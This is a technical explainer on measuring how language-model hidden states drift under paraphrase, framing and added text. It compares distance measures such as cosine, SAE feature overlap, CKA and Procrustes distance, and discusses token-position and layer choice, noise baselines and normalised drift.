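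Some studies apply a divergence to the hidden state itself, using a softmax to turn its coordinates into something like probabilities. Parupudi tested three measures of this kind. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, their correlation with the labels was about 0.14 below cosine's, because the softmax gave most of the weight to the largest coordinate.

### Overlap of sparse autoencoder features

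A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state by combining a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to correspond to recognizable topics or patterns. One can compare two hidden states by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. The index ignores how strongly each feature is active and any part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild.

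Many SAEs use a top-*k* rule. The network gives every feature a score, keeps the *k* highest and sets any negative scores among them to zero. A feature can therefore become inactive when its own score falls slightly or when competing scores rise.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens under paraphrase. They had GPT-4o reword 150 short texts, reviewed the results by hand, and computed GPT-2's average layer-8 hidden state for each version. They passed these averages through SAEs with 12,288 features and *k* set to 128. Rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of hidden states, stayed active under paraphrase 58.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for features that fire on at least half of hidden states.

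In one example, the original sentence says that the pop group BIGBANG "transcends language", and the paraphrase says that it surpasses language barriers. One feature ranked 128th for the original, the last place that the rule allows, with a score 0.022 above the cutoff. It ranked 155th for the paraphrase and was no longer selected. Many of the features in such examples have scores of zero or below even for the original, so the example shows a change in selection but not necessarily the loss of an active feature.

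The wider data show the same dependence on the cutoff. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above it. Under paraphrase, 94% of the features in the closest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. Overall, about half dropped out. If two selections of 128 features share 64, their Jaccard index is only one third. A low overlap can therefore result largely from small changes in score.

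In GPT-2, raising the SAE's *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the dictionary size hardly affected it. Rare features were much more stable in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 92.9% survived with *k* at 128. Part of the instability in GPT-2 may come from the method, since the SAEs learned to reconstruct the hidden states of single tokens but the test used averages over whole texts. Comparing the features' scores before the top-*k* step would avoid the cutoff.

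### Procrustes distance and CKA

Set measures compare two matrices, *X* and *Y*. Each row of *X* is the hidden state for an original prompt or for a single token, and the same row of *Y* is the corresponding state after the change. Paraphrases rarely match token by token, so their rows usually represent whole prompts. After a framing change, the rows can represent the tokens of the problem that both versions share.

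Both measures normally begin by subtracting each column's mean, which gives the centred matrices *X*_c and *Y*_c. Centred Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch:

*d*_P = min over *Q* of ‖*X*_c − *Y*_c *Q*‖

Here *Q* is a rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Linear CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the rows of *X* with the pattern among the rows of *Y*:

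CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*_cᵀ *Y*_c‖² / (‖*X*_cᵀ *X*_c‖ ‖*Y*_cᵀ *Y*_c‖)

The result runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 means that the patterns are identical apart from overall scale.

Neither measure registers a shift that is the same for every row. Suppose a change of tone adds one vector *c* to the hidden state of every token, so that row *i* changes from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ + *c*. The mean row changes from *x̄* to *x̄* + *c*, and centring removes the shift:

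(*x*ᵢ + *c*) − (*x̄* + *c*) = *x*ᵢ − *x̄*

So *Y*_c = *X*_c, and the formula for CKA becomes

‖*X*_cᵀ *X*_c‖² / (‖*X*_cᵀ *X*_c‖ ‖*X*_cᵀ *X*_c‖) = 1

If the same vector *c* is added to every token's hidden state, CKA is exactly 1 and centred Procrustes distance is 0, however long *c* is, because centring removes *c*. The Euclidean distance for each token is ‖*c*‖. For example, in a model with two-dimensional hidden states, every token moves by 50 if *c* is (30, 40).

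Such a shift can change a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues computed a single vector associated with refusing requests and influenced refusals by adding it to a model's hidden states. A researcher who uses CKA to study framing should therefore report the average displacement separately.

CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations because researchers use these measures to compare different networks, whose coordinates need not match. This causes a similar problem when measuring drift within one network. The next layer's weights are fixed, so rotating the hidden states would generally change its outputs, but CKA would still be 1.

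### Outliers and small samples in CKA

CKA also depends heavily on outliers. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that when some of the vectors in one copy of a set move far away together, CKA between the two copies falls towards a limit proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*). Here *ρ* is the share of vectors that stay put, and is at most one half. For a single outlier among *n* vectors, the corresponding factor is about 1/*n*.

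In a test on the hidden states of 10,000 images in an image classifier, moving some of the states far in a carefully chosen direction drove CKA to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort more than 90% of both the original and the altered sets correctly. Moving a single state also lowered CKA drastically, but only when that state moved very far.

In language models, massive activations give the first token's hidden state a far larger norm than the others, which can place it at a large distance from them. In the simple case of one coordinate per token, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of values.

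| Original | Changed | CKA, all tokens | CKA without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0, −1 | 100, 1, −2, 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 100, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.0003 | 1 |

In the top row, both prompts share an outlier, so CKA doesn't reflect a complete change in the other tokens. In the bottom row, CKA falls close to 0 because the outlier disappears, even though the other tokens stay the same.

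CKA can miss small changes in other directions for the same reason. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance principal components barely affected CKA, even when it significantly lowered probe accuracy. They also retrained an image network until a chart of the CKA between its layers looked like a Christmas tree, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. Ordinary prompts don't manipulate a network this way, but the result shows that CKA can be only loosely related to what a network does.

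Another problem arises when there are fewer rows than coordinates, as with the tokens of a short prompt. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random data. For two matrices with *n* rows and *d* columns, it simplifies to

*d* / (*d* + *n* + 1)

Unrelated data would have a CKA of 0.986 with 40 tokens and 2,880 coordinates, but 0.13 with 20,000 tokens. The bias should be smaller for real hidden states, which vary mainly in a few directions, but a CKA of 0.95 from a single short prompt could still be weak evidence of similarity.

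Murphy and colleagues saw the bias in real data when they compared brain recordings with the layers of image networks. For one type of recording, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the rows to pair each brain response with the wrong image. A debiased version of CKA, which runs from −1 to 1, correctly gave values near 0 for shuffled and random data.

The correction may not be complete. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator of CKA is still biased, and more so when the data vary in many directions. The paper mainly concerns recordings that capture only some of a brain's neurons, so researchers who have a model's complete hidden states may face less of this bias.

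### Do the measures agree?

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared Euclidean distance with cosine for successive tokens in a model's answer, rather than for two prompts. They averaged how far the hidden state moved from each token to the next over the answer and the layers, then tested whether this average distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored this with AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer ranks above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

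Furuya and Tanimura reported that Euclidean movement was a much better signal than cosine in models trained to reason at length, and concluded that the size of the movement matters more than its direction. But they scored cosine similarity, which falls as movement increases. Many of its AUROCs were far below 0.5, so it was informative with the sign reversed. Subtracting those values from 1 gives the AUROCs for cosine movement, which can be compared more fairly with the Euclidean ones.

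| Model | Benchmark | Euclidean movement | Cosine movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MATH-500 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Most of the gap disappears. In the three Qwen3 models, Euclidean movement keeps a small advantage on most benchmarks but loses it on GSM8K. In SmolLM3-3B, cosine does better on four of the five benchmarks.

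The last three rows are below 0.5 on both measures, so correct answers there involved less movement than incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.1 are not reasoning models, but gpt-oss-20b is, so the link between movement and correctness can reverse even among reasoning models. In some cases, answer length predicted correctness as well as either distance did. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, preferring shorter answers gave an AUROC of 0.83.

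Measures disagree much more when they ignore different kinds of change in the hidden states. CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore constant shifts and rotations, and their correlation was 0.99 in an experiment with system prompts. In the same experiment, the correlation between CKA and cosine was only 0.03.

Set measures can also disagree with one another. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures whether each prompt keeps the same closest neighbours after a change. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two sets of vectors can fail a test based on CKA even when all their pairwise distances are in the same order and their neighbours are therefore the same. This happens because CKA depends on the relative sizes of the distances as well as their order.

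### Choosing a measure

The table partly follows Yao and colleagues' classification of what each measure ignores. "Rotation" means applying the same rotation to both vectors if the measure compares two vectors, and rotating either set separately if it compares two sets.

| Measure | Compares | Unchanged by | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | Two vectors | Rotation; rescaling either vector | Did the state change direction? |
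| Euclidean distance | Two vectors | Rotation; adding one vector to both | How far did the state move within this layer? |
| Relative Euclidean distance | Two vectors | Rotation; rescaling both vectors equally | How large is the movement compared with the state's length? |
| L1 distance | Two vectors | Adding one vector to both; reordering the coordinates | How much did the coordinates change in total, without letting the largest change dominate? |
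| Rank correlation | Two vectors | Changes that keep the order of coordinates within each vector | Which pairs are more alike when one coordinate is extreme? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Two vectors, with a reference set | Invertible linear transformations and shifts of all the data | Is this movement unusual? |
| Causal distance | Two final-layer vectors | Changes of coordinates that preserve the output probabilities | How much do the token scores change relative to each other? |
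| KL divergence | Two next-token distributions | Anything that preserves the probabilities | Did the next-token prediction change? |
| SAE feature overlap | Two sets of active features | Changes in strength that keep the same features active | Which learned features appeared or disappeared? |
| Centred Procrustes distance | Two sets of vectors | Rotation; a constant shift | Did the arrangement of the states change in shape or size? |
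| Linear CKA | Two sets of vectors | Rotation; a constant shift; uniform rescaling | Did the pattern of similarities among the prompts change? |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Two sets of vectors | Anything that keeps the order of distances | Do prompts keep the same neighbours? |

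## Which token positions and layers should be compared?

A change to a prompt can alter some of its hidden states greatly and leave others unchanged. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its state responds to changes in earlier text but not in later text. The layer also matters, because the state at a given position holds different information at different layers.

### Text added after the question

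Suppose the apples-and-oranges problem takes up positions 1 to 40, and a researcher adds "The shop also stocks seven kinds of tea" after it. The states at positions 1 to 40 have the same inputs as before, so their true displacement is zero in every layer. Any displacement measured there is rounding error. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and the software may use a different order for a longer prompt.

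This noise should be tiny. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes a number by at most about 0.4%. If every coordinate changed by that much at random, the cosine distance would be about 0.000008, which is half the square of 0.004. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the real distance may be larger and has to be measured.

Comparing the hidden states of the question's tokens with and without extra text at the end of the prompt gives a noise level for each layer. Smaller drifts elsewhere can't be distinguished from noise. The comparison also tests the code, since a large drift at the question's tokens usually means that the code compares the wrong positions, mishandles padding or applies a chat template that alters the text before the question. The test doesn't work on models that attend in both directions, such as LLM2Vec, an adapted decoder that *Small Heads, Strong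 Decisions* (2026) describes.

If the tea sentence comes just before "How much does he spend?", it can move the states for that question but not those for the prices and quantities. Any harm it does to the calculation must arise at later positions, where the model uses those facts.

### Deferred semantic drift

Later text often changes what an earlier word means, even though it cannot change that word's hidden state. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, investigated where Gemma models register the new meaning. They built 4,090 pairs of sentences with the same opening and different endings. In one pair, "After the loud and sudden bang" leads either to fireworks or to a business that becomes an overnight success. The ambiguous word's hidden states in the two sentences had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 at every layer, because each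 token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The team then let the ambiguous word attend to the whole sentence, including the ending. The word's hidden states in the literal and metaphorical versions diverged, most strongly in layers 11 to 22. The model can therefore separate the two meanings at that position when that position has access to the ending. But the model never computes such a state in normal use, so the size of the divergence is hard to interpret.

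In normal use, information from the state at "key" reaches later words through attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. Each head multiplies a vector computed from that state by an attention weight and passes the result to the later word. Zeng and colleagues compared these contributions for literal and metaphorical endings and found the largest differences in layers 10 to 22. They call the process "deferred semantic drift".

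The vector that each head takes from "key" depends only on the shared opening, so it is identical in both versions. The endings change only the attention weights, which set how much that vector contributes to each head's output. Some of the difference in weights may come from the length of the endings, because each token's attention weights add up to 1 and a longer ending divides them among more tokens.

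Zeng and colleagues showed that later words depend on the ambiguous word's hidden state by adding a vector to that state that pointed towards either the literal or the metaphorical meaning. The model continued "This is the key" with "to the old filing cabinet" when the vector pointed towards the literal meaning, and with "to moving forward with confidence" when it pointed towards the metaphorical one.

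A drift measurement at the ambiguous word would miss this change of meaning, so drift has to be measured at or after the words that resolve the ambiguity. The range of layers may not apply to other models, since the experiments covered only Gemma.

### Text added before the question

Text placed before the question can change all of the question's hidden states, but it also shifts their positions. If "Ugh, this homework is ruining my evening!" takes up ten tokens, the word at position 12 moves to position 22. Comparing position 12 in both prompts would compare two different words, so the measured drift would be large even if the complaint had little effect.

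When prompts differ in length, researchers have to match tokens by their text rather than their position number. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares a 166-token prompt with a 142-token version without the 24-token section that instructs the model to choose the best option for the next eight months. The missing section occupies positions 83 to 106, so position 107 in the longer prompt corresponds to position 83 in the shorter one. Headings that appear in both prompts, such as SITUATION and TASK, serve as anchors for aligning the text between them.

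Matching individual tokens doesn't always work, because one added space can change how the tokenizer splits a word. In an example from *TokDrift*, the tokenizer splits the code ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, the tokens become "." and " factorial", so the two versions share no tokens. It is safer to locate the text by its characters and compare the last token of each version, since the model has processed the whole word by that point.

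Even correctly matched words may not have comparable states, because the first token of a prompt often has a massive activation. If the model adds no start token of its own, the question's first word comes first in the original prompt but not when a complaint precedes it, so the comparison should leave that word out. The change in position is itself less of a problem in models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Moving the whole question by ten tokens doesn't change the distances within it.

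### Five places to compare

| States compared | Can draw on the whole prompt? | Same token in both prompts? | Can text after the question change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's text | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Mean of all tokens | Only the last token can | No | Yes, even if no original state moves |
| The same span in both prompts | Only up to the end of the span | Usually | No, if the span is in the question |
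| Chat-template tokens before the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added marker at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last token of the full prompt is the natural choice for studying an answer, because the reply starts from there. But as with KL divergence, a small drift in that token's final-layer state may only mean that both prompts lead to the same first word. The model can still attend to "four" or "five" later, when it does the calculation.

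The last tokens of two prompts may also differ, which affects the distance between their hidden states. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested whether Wikipedia passages with closer hidden states also had more similar next-token predictions. All the passages ended in a full stop, and at that token both Euclidean distance and angle tracked the similarity of the predictions increasingly well with depth. At the fourth token from the end, which varied between passages, angle tracked it only in later layers, and Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with it.

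Chat templates add the same tokens after every user message to mark its end and the start of the reply, so differently worded prompts can be compared at identical tokens. All of these tokens can draw on the whole message, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last one. At the earlier ones, the next token is always the same, so the final-layer state need not differ much between prompts, though middle-layer states still may. Delimiters can also have massive activations, so it is worth checking the norms of these states before computing cosines.

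Models without a chat template need some other fixed ending. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes PromptEOL, which combines the text with a prompt for its meaning in one word and takes the hidden state at the end. This gives usable sentence vectors without further training, but it measures how the model summarizes a problem, which may differ from how it solves one. Ending with a new marker token avoids the summarizing task, but in *StateSwap* the marker's embedding stays at its initial value, so the model has never learned to process it.

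Comparing the same span in both prompts works well for distractors and framing changes that leave the problem's text intact. For example, it can show whether the model processes "How much does he spend?" differently after a complaint about homework. It works less well for paraphrases, which may share only a few words with the original.

Spans can also include tokens whose hidden states cannot change. If a one-word edit changes the 30th of 40 tokens, the first 29 have zero displacement. Averaging over all 40 would reduce the measured drift to about a quarter of the average for the other 11. The average should start at the first token that differs.

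Mean pooling uses every token, but it mixes states that draw on different amounts of text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) tested it by giving Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and using CKA to compare the arrangement of the model's hidden states with that of an image model's vectors for the pictures. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did about as well as using a single token near the end of the prompt. Averaging over text that the model generated did better, with a CKA of 0.41 compared with 0.18 for the prompt.

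*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also found an advantage for averaging over generated text. It uses hidden states to identify the step at which an AI agent made a mistake. On one benchmark, averaging Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states over each step identified the correct step 39% of the time, compared with 29% for using last tokens. On another, both methods scored 21%. Results from generated text therefore only weakly support averaging over prompts.

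The choice of position also affects which layer looks best. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), linear probes could distinguish rhetorical questions from ordinary ones at earlier layers with mean-pooled states than with last-token states. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Mean pooling may work earlier because it combines information from many tokens at once, while the last token needs several layers of attention to collect it.

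### How mean pooling creates drift

Adding text to a prompt moves the mean even when every original state stays put. Let *a* be the mean of the *n* original states and *b* the mean of the *m* added ones. The new mean is (*na* + *mb*)/(*n* + *m*), and subtracting the original mean gives

(*na* + *mb*)/(*n* + *m*) − *a* = (*m*/(*n* + *m*)) (*b* − *a*)

With 40 original tokens and 20 added ones, the mean moves a third of the way from *a* to *b*. If *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 1), the new mean is (0.67, 0.33), and its cosine distance from *a* is 0.11. When the 20 added tokens follow the question, none of this drift comes from a change in how the model processed the question.

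If the added text comes earlier, the original states can move as well. Let *δ* be their average displacement. The displacement of the mean is then

(*n*/(*n* + *m*)) *δ* + (*m*/(*n* + *m*)) (*b* − *a*)

With the same token counts, this is two thirds of *δ* plus a third of the gap. Mean pooling therefore shrinks the real movement and adds an artificial one, which can point in any direction and so may hide or exaggerate the real movement. Averaging only the 40 original tokens in each prompt gives *δ* alone.

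Some embedding models use a weighted average that favours later tokens. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* gives SGPT as an example. Text added at the end then influences the result more than it would in an ordinary mean.

A massive activation makes the artefact depend on the distance measure. Suppose the first token's state has a length of 1,000 and the other states have lengths of about 1. The mean of 40 tokens' states then has a length of about 25, and the mean of 60 has a length of about 17. They are about 8 apart in Euclidean distance, several times the length of an ordinary state, but their cosine distance is close to 0. Leaving out the first token removes this effect but not the one in the formula above.

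### Opposite results at the final layer

In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, using six rules that changed the style of variable names and 18 that added spaces. They compared the hidden states of the original and rewritten programs at the last token of each altered stretch. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose through the early layers, mostly levelled off in the middle and dropped at the last layer. Low similarity at the input is expected, because the rewrites usually put different tokens at the positions compared, and different tokens have different embeddings.

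Two spacing rules, which changed "()" to "( )" and ")." to ") .", kept the similarity low even in the middle layers. Li, Deng and Nie link these to the rules that most often changed whether the model's output was correct. But the three rules they name as having the largest effect are two catch-all rules and the first spacing rule, so the link between low similarity and changes in correctness is weak.

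They also conclude that middle layers represent the meaning of code, since similarity is higher there. But when they plotted the middle-layer displacements in two dimensions, the points formed separate groups for different rewrite rules, so the middle layers still contained information about which superficial change had taken place.

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in the final layers. They wrote 400 three-step causal chains in English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and reversed versions that began with the final effect and worked back to the cause. They compared the hidden states of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat at the last token of each chain, using only pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. The hidden states for forward and reversed Chinese chains were least similar in the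 middle layers, but similarity was fairly high in the final layers for all the comparisons.

They interpret this as evidence that successful reasoning leads to the same internal representation whatever the wording. However, the question comes after the chain, so the state at the end of the chain cannot depend on the question or contain the model's answer to it. High similarity there might only mean that both chains have reached the end of a sentence and that similar text is likely to follow.

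Final-layer results can differ because similarity there depends heavily on the next token. In a different experiment, Haim and McNamee asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as what month comes two months after May. Changing the hidden state at the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing it at the last token affected the answer mainly in the last third. In those later layers, the angle between hidden states also tracked how similar their next-token predictions were.

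Two versions of a program can do the same thing but lead a model to predict different next tokens. The *TokDrift* rules apply throughout a program, so a model that has processed many unusual spaces may become more likely to predict another. Because "len" with a space in front is a different token from "len" without one, this could lower the final-layer similarity even if the model represents both programs in the same way. Comparing the next-token distributions at the same positions would test this explanation.

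The studies also selected their examples differently. *TokDrift* measured the effects of its rewrites without requiring correct outputs. *Under the Shadow of Babel* excluded pairs with a wrong answer. This removed at least 23% of the Chinese pairs, the share in which the model got the reversed chain wrong. Without the excluded pairs, we can't tell whether states converge only when the model reasons correctly. Interpreting the high final-layer cosines also requires a baseline from unrelated chains.

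### What the middle layers encode

Middle layers often give the most useful summary of a text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the hidden states of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the model.

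Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer favours the middle layers, because some layer will come out ahead by chance. But the average score over all 32 tasks also peaked at intermediate layers, which is harder to explain by chance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on larger decoder models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers and was 10% to 20% better there than in early or late layers.

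Early layers seem more sensitive to the surface of the text. When Skean and colleagues put random tokens into prompts for Pythia-410M, the spread of token states across directions increased most in the first few layers. This fits *TokDrift*, where similarity rises after the input, although random tokens are a much cruder change than a rewrite that preserves meaning.

Skean and colleagues also found that this spread, measured as entropy, dips sharply in the middle layers of decoder models. They interpreted the dip as the model compressing information and discarding irrelevant detail, which might also make paraphrases converge there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a simpler cause for much of the dip, in that the first token's state vector becomes so long in these layers that it dominates the entropy calculation. When they removed the feedforward update that causes this in Llama-3-8B,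 entropy stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. A dip in entropy is therefore poor evidence that the other tokens' states have become more alike.

Different layers work best for summarizing text and for producing an answer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the model's output step to intermediate states to see which answer each layer would produce. In the larger models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, then rose sharply. A linear probe classified the same questions best in the middle layers. Drift in those layers may therefore involve information that the model has not yet turned into an answer.

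The best layer depends on the measurement. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared layers in 25 models on 13 datasets. With mean pooling, which averages hidden states across tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs. With a special classification token, which many encoder models use as a summary, the best layer was late in 67% of runs. Most of the models were encoders, and the few decoders were small and tested only on multiple-choice questions, so these percentages may not apply to current chat models.

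The best layer also depends on whether the text is in the prompt or generated by the model. Wang, Isola and Cheung found that intermediate layers matched the image model most closely for prompt tokens, and that late layers also matched well for generated tokens, but they leave the reason open. A layer chosen from work on prompts may therefore be a poor choice for measuring drift during a reply.

### Choosing a layer and reporting the depth profile

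A researcher who measures drift at every layer and reports only the largest effect will overstate it. Suppose paraphrases and meaning-changing edits produce the same drift at all 32 layers of a model. If the layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The largest of the 32 estimated differences would on average be about two standard errors above zero.

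Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so neighbouring layers are not independent. This makes the problem smaller than these figures suggest, but trying several positions and distance measures makes it larger. The largest raw value can also be an artifact of the distance measure. For example, Euclidean drift can peak near the last layer because the states have the largest norms there.

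The simplest solution is to choose the layer before looking at the results. The last layer is a reasonable choice for studying what the model is about to write, and a middle layer for studying how it represents a problem. Another option is to choose the layer using one half of the prompts and report the effect in the other half. All versions of a problem should stay in the same half, or the second half will not be a fair test.

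Batra and colleagues propose choosing a layer from the geometry of its hidden states, without looking at task results, which avoids picking a layer because it gives the desired result. Their index picked one of the three best layers in 52% of tests, while the final layer was among the best three in 39%. However, the tests used encoders and measured task performance, and a layer that is good for classifying text may not suit measuring drift.

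A permutation test lets a researcher search all the layers and still get a valid result. For each problem, the researcher subtracts the paraphrase's drift from the edit's drift at every layer, then tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of that problem's differences. Reversing the signs at all layers together preserves the correlations between layers. The researcher then averages the differences over the problems and records the largest average at any layer. Repeating the coin tosses and averaging thousands of times shows how large this maximum tends to be by chance if the two changes have equivalent effects. The maximum from the original differences is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the random ones.

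A full depth profile shows the drift at every layer, from the embeddings to the last, for a fixed position and distance measure. It should include the typical drift between unrelated prompts at each layer, since that baseline can change with depth. The uncertainty at each layer should come from resampling whole problems, because tokens and paraphrases from the same problem are not independent. The last point should be labeled as coming before or after the model's final normalization.

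Plotting depth as a percentage makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers, but layers at the same percentage don't necessarily serve the same function. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the early stage of broad attention lasts for only the first layer in some models and for about 20% of the layers in others. Averaging profiles from several models can therefore make a sharp change look gradual if it occurs at a different depth in each.

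A profile of total drift also doesn't identify the layer that caused it. If *u*_ℓ is the update that layer *ℓ* adds for the original prompt and *u*′_ℓ is its update for the changed prompt, the displacement after that layer is

Δ_ℓ = Δ_{ℓ−1} + (*u*′_ℓ − *u*_ℓ)

If a layer adds the same update to both hidden states, the displacement between them stays the same, so a large displacement at layer 20 may have arisen entirely at layer 5. Plotting the length of *u*′_ℓ − *u*_ℓ beside the total displacement shows where the model adds new differences. The total displacement can also shrink while the updates differ greatly, if a later layer cancels a difference that an earlier one introduced.

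## What controls does a drift measurement need?

A cosine distance of 0.05 between the hidden states of a prompt and its paraphrase is hard to interpret by itself. Part of it may be rounding error, and part may be what any edit of that size would cause. Researchers also need to know how far the hidden state moves when the prompt is unchanged, how far apart the hidden states of unrelated prompts are, and how much drift comes from an edit of similar size that isn't the kind being studied.

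### The same prompt run again

Simply rerunning the same prompt usually reproduces the first run exactly, so it underestimates the noise. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and getting identical results every time. The results can change with the batch size (the number of prompts processed together), because batch size affects the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

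Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size affects hidden states at the last prompt token, using batches of 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the median relative Euclidean distance between the hidden states from two runs of the same prompt at different batch sizes.

| Number format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
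| float16 (16 bits) | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | Overflows |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |

Keeping the number format fixed doesn't remove this noise. In Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the hidden states slightly further than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did.

How much the noise matters depends on the distance measure. Noise of 0.013 in relative Euclidean distance corresponds to a cosine distance of at most 0.00008, less than 0.2% of a cosine drift of 0.05. The same drift is about 0.32 in relative Euclidean distance, so the noise is 4% of it. Nearest-neighbour overlap is even more sensitive to noise. In bfloat16, changing the batch size reduced the average overlap between each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in the two runs to 0.95. An overlap of 0.95 after a paraphrase may therefore be entirely noise.

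Rounding noise in deeper layers was typically only 1.6 times that in the third layer, so it cannot explain a drift that rises tenfold through the model.

Generated text needs a separate reference, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token the model picks and so cause large drift during a reply, even when the prompt is identical. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the 20th token, the two runs were on different tokens for 25% of prompts, and the median CKA between the runs' hidden states had fallen to 0.64.

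Comparisons of written answers have the same problem. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran prompts repeatedly on GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, a setting that should always select the most likely token. Distinct answers made up 24% of the runs with identical prompts and 57% of the runs with reworded ones. Without the 24% figure, a researcher would attribute all the variation under reworded prompts to the wording.

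Padding can also create drift. Prompts in a batch need equal lengths, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones and uses an attention mask so the model ignores them. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated a common programming error by leaving up to 128 filler tokens unmasked before each prompt. The cosine similarity between padded and unpadded states fell sharply in Llama 2 and two small Qwen models but changed little in Gemma models.

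Even with a correct mask, filler placed before the text can change the text's position numbers. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes that this happens even if the filler's embedding is zero. When a study needs only the prompt's hidden states, placing the filler after the text keeps the position numbers unchanged and prevents the filler from affecting those states, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. The researcher must then read the last real token, not the last filler token. To test the code, the researcher can run some prompts with and without padding and check that the difference is no larger than the batch-size noise.

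### Unrelated prompts and normalised drift

The upper reference, *d*_unrelated, is the average distance between unrelated prompts at the same layer and token position. A simple way to compute it is to compare each original prompt with the changed versions of other prompts. This keeps the length, format and style of the changed versions the same as in the drift measurement.

If *d* is the measured drift and *d*_same is the distance between repeated runs of the same prompt, then

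normalised drift = (*d* − *d*_same) / (*d*_unrelated − *d*_same)

A value of 0 means the change moved the hidden state no further than noise does, and a value of 1 means it moved the state as far as an unrelated prompt typically is from the original. Values above 1 are possible because some pairs are further apart than average.

Suppose a prompt and its paraphrase have a cosine of 0.95, so *d* is 0.05, and take *d*_same as zero. If unrelated prompts have an average cosine of 0.8, as in Pythia-6.9B, *d*_unrelated is 0.2 and the normalised drift is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. If their average cosine is 0.2, as in Llama-3.1-8B, *d*_unrelated is 0.8 and the normalised drift is 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. The same cosine therefore gives four times as much normalised drift in Pythia-6.9B as in Llama-3.1-8B.

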